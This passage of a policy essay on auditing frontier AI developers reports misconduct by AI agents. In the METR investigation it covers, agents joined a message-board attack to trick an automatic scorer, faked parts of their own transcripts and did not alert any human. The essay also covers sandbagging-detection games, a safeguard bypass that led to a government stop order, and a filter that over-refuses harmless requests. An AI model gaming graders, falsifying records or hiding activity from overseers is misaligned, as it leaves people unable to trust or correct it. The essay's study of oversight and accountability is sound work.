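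OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. One miss in 100 is decent evidence that fewer than 5% of the messages came from agents missing from the collection.

The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the fuller collection, that agents had faked parts of their own records by appearing to run one command while running another. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The examples were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. If the work had ended after the second visit, METR would have published without knowing that some of its evidence was false.

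The public also learned more about the agents' motives from the investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that the earlier accounts came from the parties involved and lacked some of METR's figures. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the board, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

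METR also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Interviews can add information even when investigators cannot see the records. For example, OpenAI staff told the investigators that the company's models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

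The roughly 1,300 transcripts also can't be used in the sampling calculation above. OpenAI selected them because the agents had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so they reveal a great deal about the attack but can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI helped by letting those agents process ten times as much text. But the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the attack. One agent described a malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR saw no outright lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them. An auditor in that position needs either a model from another developer to do the reading or many more people.

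### Records of training

OpenAI's account, which no outsider has checked, suggests that the excluded question about training was important. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI found complex cheating becoming more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and wrote that training had reinforced it.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, had proposed such checks in July. It worries that a model might show warning signs partway through training and lose them, or learn to hide them, before the finished version reaches any tester. MINT Research describes the three levels of access that Apollo wants:

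- intermediate versions of the model, which evaluators could test as they would a finished one
- the training data, the tasks and the model's attempts at them
- a record of each change the developer made during training, and what prompted it

The last of these is the most intrusive and perhaps the most revealing. A developer that sees alarming reasoning might retrain the model on better-looking examples. Each correction can be sensible, but enough of them may teach the model to write reassuring text.

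Apollo gave intermediate versions of one OpenAI model some extra training and then tested them. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its automatic grader over its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that such tendencies can change a lot during training, but not that they vanish before release, which is the point most important to Apollo's argument.

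### A test in which neither side saw the other's secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through a company's ordinary interface, the company receives them in plain text and may train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but companies almost never hand over the weights of their best models.

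In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tried a way around this. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, on unpublished safety questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, using a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It then signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so that Google and AVERI can confirm it is what they agreed on. Google sends in the encrypted weights, AVERI sends in the encrypted questions, and the code runs only after both sides have approved it. The results go to AVERI, and the enclave shuts down.

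Each side may also want to keep some of its code private. Trask and colleagues let a company black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can't read the hidden code but knows that it can't leak the questions.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the weights of Google's model and Google could not see the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test the same way with its own questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, used only public material and so protected no secrets.

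The pilot fell short of its own design. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. The method also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together to cheat, but Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. MINT Research notes that Google's own services signed and verified the record of what was running. AVERI was therefore still trusting Google to some extent, and using a different cloud provider would be an obvious improvement.

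AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. The pilot also tested the model only through queries. An enclave could in principle run an auditor's program on a model's activations, but it cannot show what the company's staff did or whether customers get the same model.

### Why companies limit access

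A frontier model's weights cost a great deal to produce, and a thief who copied them would also get whatever dangerous abilities the model has. Goyal and colleagues add that even queries can help a rival imitate a model or recover parts of its training data. Logs contain customers' private conversations, and competitors could learn from training records how a company gets its results. Outsiders have security failures too, and METR has had a key stolen and a database exposed.

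The time it takes to collect records also limits what an auditor can see. When METR asked OpenAI on 3 August for a wider set of records, OpenAI chose to carry on with the existing ones because collecting the rest would take much longer. It provided most of what METR wanted less than two weeks later, which suggests that delay was an obstacle but not a decisive one. Apollo argues that reviews of training can run alongside the training without delaying a release.

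Secure enclaves address some of these concerns, such as copied weights and leaked test questions, better than others, and they slow the computation by less than 5%. Most of the expense comes from legal agreements and code review, and it should fall as companies reuse them. The pilot model fit on a single chip, but the largest models need many, so Trask and colleagues still have to show that the method works at that scale.

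The practical way to audit logs and training records is for auditors to work on the company's premises and take nothing away. This protects the files but makes the audit worse. METR says in several places that it could not confirm a detail because it noticed the gap only after leaving OpenAI's offices. Companies can fix this by letting auditors come back, as OpenAI did. Nothing technical can stop an auditor from remembering a training method, so companies will have to rely on contracts to keep it secret, as they do with departing employees.

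### What would show that shallow access is enough

Researchers could settle much of this with a blind trial. They would plant a different fault in each of 60 copies of a model, such as a hidden goal, an ability it conceals in tests, or a habit of faking its records. Two audit teams with equal time and computing power would then look for the faults. One team could only query the models, while the other could also examine their activations, training records and logs. If the query team found all 60 faults, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20 faults of that sort. The trial would have to include some kinds of fault that neither team had practised on, and the models would have to be good at recognising when they are being tested.

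One precedent is AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), which evaluated ten ways of catching a model that deliberately performs below its ability. Goyal and colleagues cite another game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but one game with one planted objective doesn't establish how often they need it.

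Even a perfect score for the query team would show only that it can find faults in the model. No query could have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June. A test of how much auditors need to see to judge a company's conduct should compare their conclusions from the initial documents with their conclusions after asking for more. If the extra material rarely changed their minds over a few dozen audits, the initial documents would be enough.

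METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report gives small and mixed evidence on how much an auditor must see. The passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version made little difference to METR's conclusions, but answers from Anthropic's staff made more. METR's concern that some training tasks might have rewarded a model for seeking power went from significant to minor after Anthropic described further scans and a human review. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage tests had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became a little less worried about that ability, but a little more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

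## Can auditors be independent of the companies that let them in?

METR could question Anthropic's staff for that review because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic can refuse next time. Even an honest auditor in that position can have reasons to be lenient.

Suppose the company behind the hospital agent needs an audit. It can choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation. It pays the fee and can hire a different auditor next year. It decides which logs and staff the auditor sees, and if it may edit the report, it can remove the most damaging paragraph by claiming it reveals a trade secret. It can later offer the lead auditor a better-paid job. These powers can bias the audit without a bribe, because an auditor who expects to lose the client after a harsh report only has to be a little generous in each close call.

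A company keeps much of this influence even if it doesn't pay the auditor. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it would have much less to study if those developers stopped giving it access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

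About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the experiment changed several things at once. It randomly assigned each of them an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

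Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they became more honest only at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the false reports came from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

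The plants responded too. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The old system already required auditors to be certified and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Those safeguards did little while the plant still chose and paid its auditor. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

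Some parts of the Gujarat example apply to AI better than others. Engineers can repeat a soot measurement and agree on the answer, and a second team could likewise check whether a safety filter was running. But a second rating of a model's overall risk would only be another judgement. Gujarat also had many audit firms to assign, while frontier AI has a handful. The state's regulator could punish plants that broke the limits, so a truthful report had consequences. The fall in pollution is therefore weak evidence that audits work when companies can ignore the findings.

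### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let it keep off its books. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

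Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A committee of the company's board now hires the auditor, instead of the managers whose figures the auditor checks. Auditors may not sell most consulting services to companies they audit. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors and gets most of its funding from a levy on listed companies.

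Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those rates exaggerate the problem, since inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. The board has also had problems with staff leaving to join audit firms. In 2018, US prosecutors charged six people over a scheme in which the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly through staff it had hired from the board.

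For AI, the most useful part of this history is the inspection of auditors. Without it, clients and investors could not have spotted most of those thin audits. Nobody yet routinely inspects AI evaluators, although California's new scheme for verification organisations would let the state withdraw its recognition from a bad one.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly independent audits of AI software that employers use to score or screen job applicants. Under Local Law 144, the auditor must test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

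For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the bias audits required by New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

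The city did little to find out. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Illinois's audit duty for frontier developers avoids the worst of this because it applies according to a developer's computing power and revenue. Its bans on shared financial interests and result-based fees are sensible, but the company still picks and pays the auditor, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. Judging by the Indian evidence, an Illinois auditor will probably report a blatant breach less reliably than one assigned by the state would. Nobody will repeat a sample of the auditor's work to check it.

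### The September pledges

In September 2026 the companies offered to go further than the law required. After an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning of human extinction, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. According to Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, access badges, and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings about risks, incidents, practices and the access they got or were refused, and Anthropic would have no editorial control. Musk and Altman backed the plan within hours. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

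An embedded evaluator is an assessor who works in the company's building for months and can hear about the message board that nobody reported upwards. But the evaluator also eats lunch with the engineers, needs their help every day, and may start to see the company's problems as the engineers do.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

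- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not pay according to the findings.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact for a limited time and only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
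- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues if the findings are bad.
- Access matches that of senior employees who do similar risk work, including candid one-to-one talks with staff.

The same day, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, working through its AI business, Faculty. The choice seems to conflict with the Forum's ban on other significant business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic adds that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work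 over five years, and that no standards exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but separated before Enron collapsed. Unlike Andersen, which sold services to Enron, Accenture is mainly Anthropic's customer. It therefore has its own interest in knowing whether the product is safe, but it has also built a business on that product, so a frightening report could hurt both companies.

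### The negotiations over publication

The pledges did not specify who would decide what counted as a secret, and OpenAI had started from strict terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which OpenAI published ten months before the pledges, explained that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI's sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models, anything an assessor discovered by using them, and the contract's own terms as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and it never tied payment to results.

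In September 2026 OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence" instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also published principles for assessors, which include time for it to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A short delay is standard for security flaws, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay with no fixed limit could also keep a finding quiet until after a product launch.

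On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. An evaluator limited to one client depends on that client more and loses the chance to recognise a fault already seen elsewhere.

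According to the fuller summary in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators disclose when the cuts were large.

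### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, during these negotiations, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

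The three reject that explanation and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

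Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages. A company must be able to discipline someone who leaks its secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But an employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem now has to guess what they are allowed to say. Clear written permission to discuss safety matters with an evaluator would protect both the company and the employee, and an evaluator could ask for it before starting work.

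### What the agreements allow

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

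METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a company can hold back without a veto. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and did.

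By contrast, METR could state at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, that no important redactions had gone unmentioned. The November subject made the conflict worse, because evidence about how fast a company's research is moving largely describes its best methods. Anthropic's reason may be sound, but readers still have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's for much of the case, which makes METR's own independence matter more.

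OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November, when it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for models that secretly subvert control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings. The table compares the public terms of five arrangements.

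| Arrangement | Ties to the industry | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays; Accenture is also a large customer | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic says it signs off reports from evaluators new to it |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no funding from frontier developers | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic may redact but not veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI may request redactions; staff remarks need confirmation |
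| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Anthropic invested in it in 2025 | Models' inner workings | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

Transluce's access falls short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

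The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most damaging term in the table. If Transluce found that a successor to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack behaved the same way, it could tell OpenAI's board committee but not the public.

Apollo's team of six works under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo may explain publicly what it couldn't assess, but it cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that an employee's account of why somebody dismissed an alert, which may not be written down anywhere, can become public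 only with OpenAI's help.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

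Mowshowitz calls all four good choices and welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. In the same post, he concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge, which seems right. The terms are still better than those of OpenAI's standard contract a year earlier, which did not allow assessors to disclose its terms.

### The White House Accord and the other companies

OpenAI presents the November agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the Accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much looser than the September promises, because a company could meet it by partnering with an evaluator for six weeks, on one model, while keeping a right to approve the report. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met the Accord, but worries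 that the Accord is quietly replacing the stronger pledge.

The White House's 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors may lead more companies to embed outside evaluators. The Forum's letter cites public support for embedding from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Musk. Google and Meta also took part in METR's spring report. But supportive posts and a one-month exercise don't give evaluators continuing access inside a company, and the published embedding terms come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

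### Who evaluates the evaluators

The Forum has a longer standard for independence, called AEF-1, with a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. METR used it in the spring, and Transluce will use it at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 would miss several obvious conflicts of interest.

The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Somebody who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals cover a longer period; *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November assessment, where METR recorded a "No" on simultaneous employment while one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Another example is Tom Cunningham, who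 left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the spring report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report doesn't mention his recent employment.

AEF-1 also forbids the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by that company's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but AEF-1 would not bar the work on that ground. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

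People involved in the Forum had answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, which the second post then criticized. The standard contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and METR itself disclosed the job talks. That weakens the charge of concealment but not the complaint about the checklist. The Forum could quickly add a two-line question about the past few years and pending offers. Even then, disclosure would only warn readers. Sarbanes-Oxley went further by making some auditors wait a year before joining a client, and OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors also include cooling-off periods.

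A broader charge is that the evaluators all come from the same small community. Bak-Coleman's first post linked the Forum's members to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the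 work.

These ties could bias a report in either direction. A funder with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring findings, while one who fears catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. A shared outlook could also lead every evaluator to overlook the same undramatic harm, such as the hospital agent's missing allergy warnings. Accenture is outside this circle, which is a reason to include it, but it has the commercial ties that the nonprofits avoid. With so few candidates, a company probably gets a better check by hiring evaluators of both kinds than by looking for a single evaluator with no ties at all.

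### Remedies

Having a regulator assign auditors is the option with the strongest evidence, which comes from Gujarat, and it stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. California's AB 1, with its state-assigned evaluators, comes closest to this. The draft federal Great American AI Act would let the company choose from a licensed list, which keeps out incompetent auditors but still lets licensed firms compete for clients by being agreeable. A regulator would also have little choice if only five evaluators were qualified and three of them had ties to the company.

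Pooled fees remove the threat of lost income. Suppose the large developers had combined revenue of $150 billion a year and paid a levy of 0.01%, which would raise $15 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs about $1 million, so the pool could fund up to 15 of them. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $50,000. The pool would not stop a company from withholding access, so it works better alongside a legal right of access.

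Rotating auditors looks weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not keep auditors honest, perhaps because an auditor who loses one plant needs to impress the next. In AI, rotation would also lose the knowledge that auditors had spent months building about a particular company's systems. Rotating individual auditors while keeping the same organisation, as American accounting does, preserves more of that knowledge.

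Protected publication would help soonest, because companies could grant it by contract. Evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI can already say when redactions affected their conclusions. The next step would be to have an outside party rule on disputed redactions within, say, 30 days, and to send the complete report to a public authority. Transluce's complete report goes to a committee of OpenAI's foundation, which is useful but keeps the redacted material within the OpenAI group.

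Government evaluators don't depend on the company for fees or contract renewals. But they may want a job there, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. Britain's and America's institutes have also relied on companies' agreement for access, so a company could punish them for a harsh report by withdrawing access, as it could with METR. A statutory right of entry would end that dependence, but not political pressure from ministers who want a national champion to succeed or who dislike its owner.

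Back-checks would strengthen any of these. After an auditor finished a report, a second team could pick a tenth of its factual checks at random and repeat them. The auditor would not know in advance which checks would be picked, so carelessness on any of them could be caught.

### Evidence that voluntary access works

Some evidence already favours voluntary access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, even though the review had embarrassed the company.

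That is one case, and METR had agreed with Anthropic on the most important point. A harder test would be an evaluator concluding, a few weeks before launch, that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI faces a smaller test soon. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the details are not final, so a critical report from its six-week pilot could affect what OpenAI offers.

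A public record kept over a few years could provide better evidence on this question than any single case. Evaluators would list each request for access, each refusal, each redaction and the reason given for it, and whether the company renewed the arrangement. If companies invited back 12 of 15 favourable evaluators but only 3 of 10 critical ones, voluntary access would be creating the pressure its critics fear.

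A trial modeled on the one in Gujarat would be stronger still. A public body could draw 100 factual claims from the companies' risk reports, such as which monitors were running and when staff responded to alerts. The companies' chosen evaluators would check every claim, and then a randomly assigned team with the same access would check them all again without seeing the first results. If the chosen evaluators confirmed 95 claims and the assigned team confirmed 93, letting companies choose and pay their evaluators would seem to matter little for claims of this sort. If the assigned team confirmed only 60, the companies' audits would have the same problem as the factory audits in Gujarat.

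## Can governments be trusted with the power to stop AI systems?

Nobody has run a trial like that on governments, and so far there is only one large case to judge them by. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and customers began getting Fable 5 back on 1 July.

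### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had filters against requests that could help with cyberattacks, among other things. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told government officials about the launch several times beforehand and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another source told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

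On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

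Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). It did not order a shutdown, but the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

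David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's side on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying the government had then acted "reluctantly". Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, according to a Semafor report relayed by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

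Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It still obeyed the order, and repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a process set by statute.

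Two weeks of talks followed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 barred. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

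The main technical change was a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. After the model returned, some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### A law written for exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as Just Security notes, but it had never used export law to control who could use an AI model.

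Under that law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to the person's home country, which is called a "deemed export." The rule fits a model's weights, which an engineer could copy and take away. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that an export. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. However, the essay points out that the rules don't treat compiled software as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it.

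The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still finds the legal authority plausible, though he calls the facts murky. He adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

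Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, so the courts did not rule on the order.

### Judging the order

It seems fair to judge any stop order by whether officials had good evidence, responded in proportion to the danger, acted in time and gave reasons, whether the company could appeal, and whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

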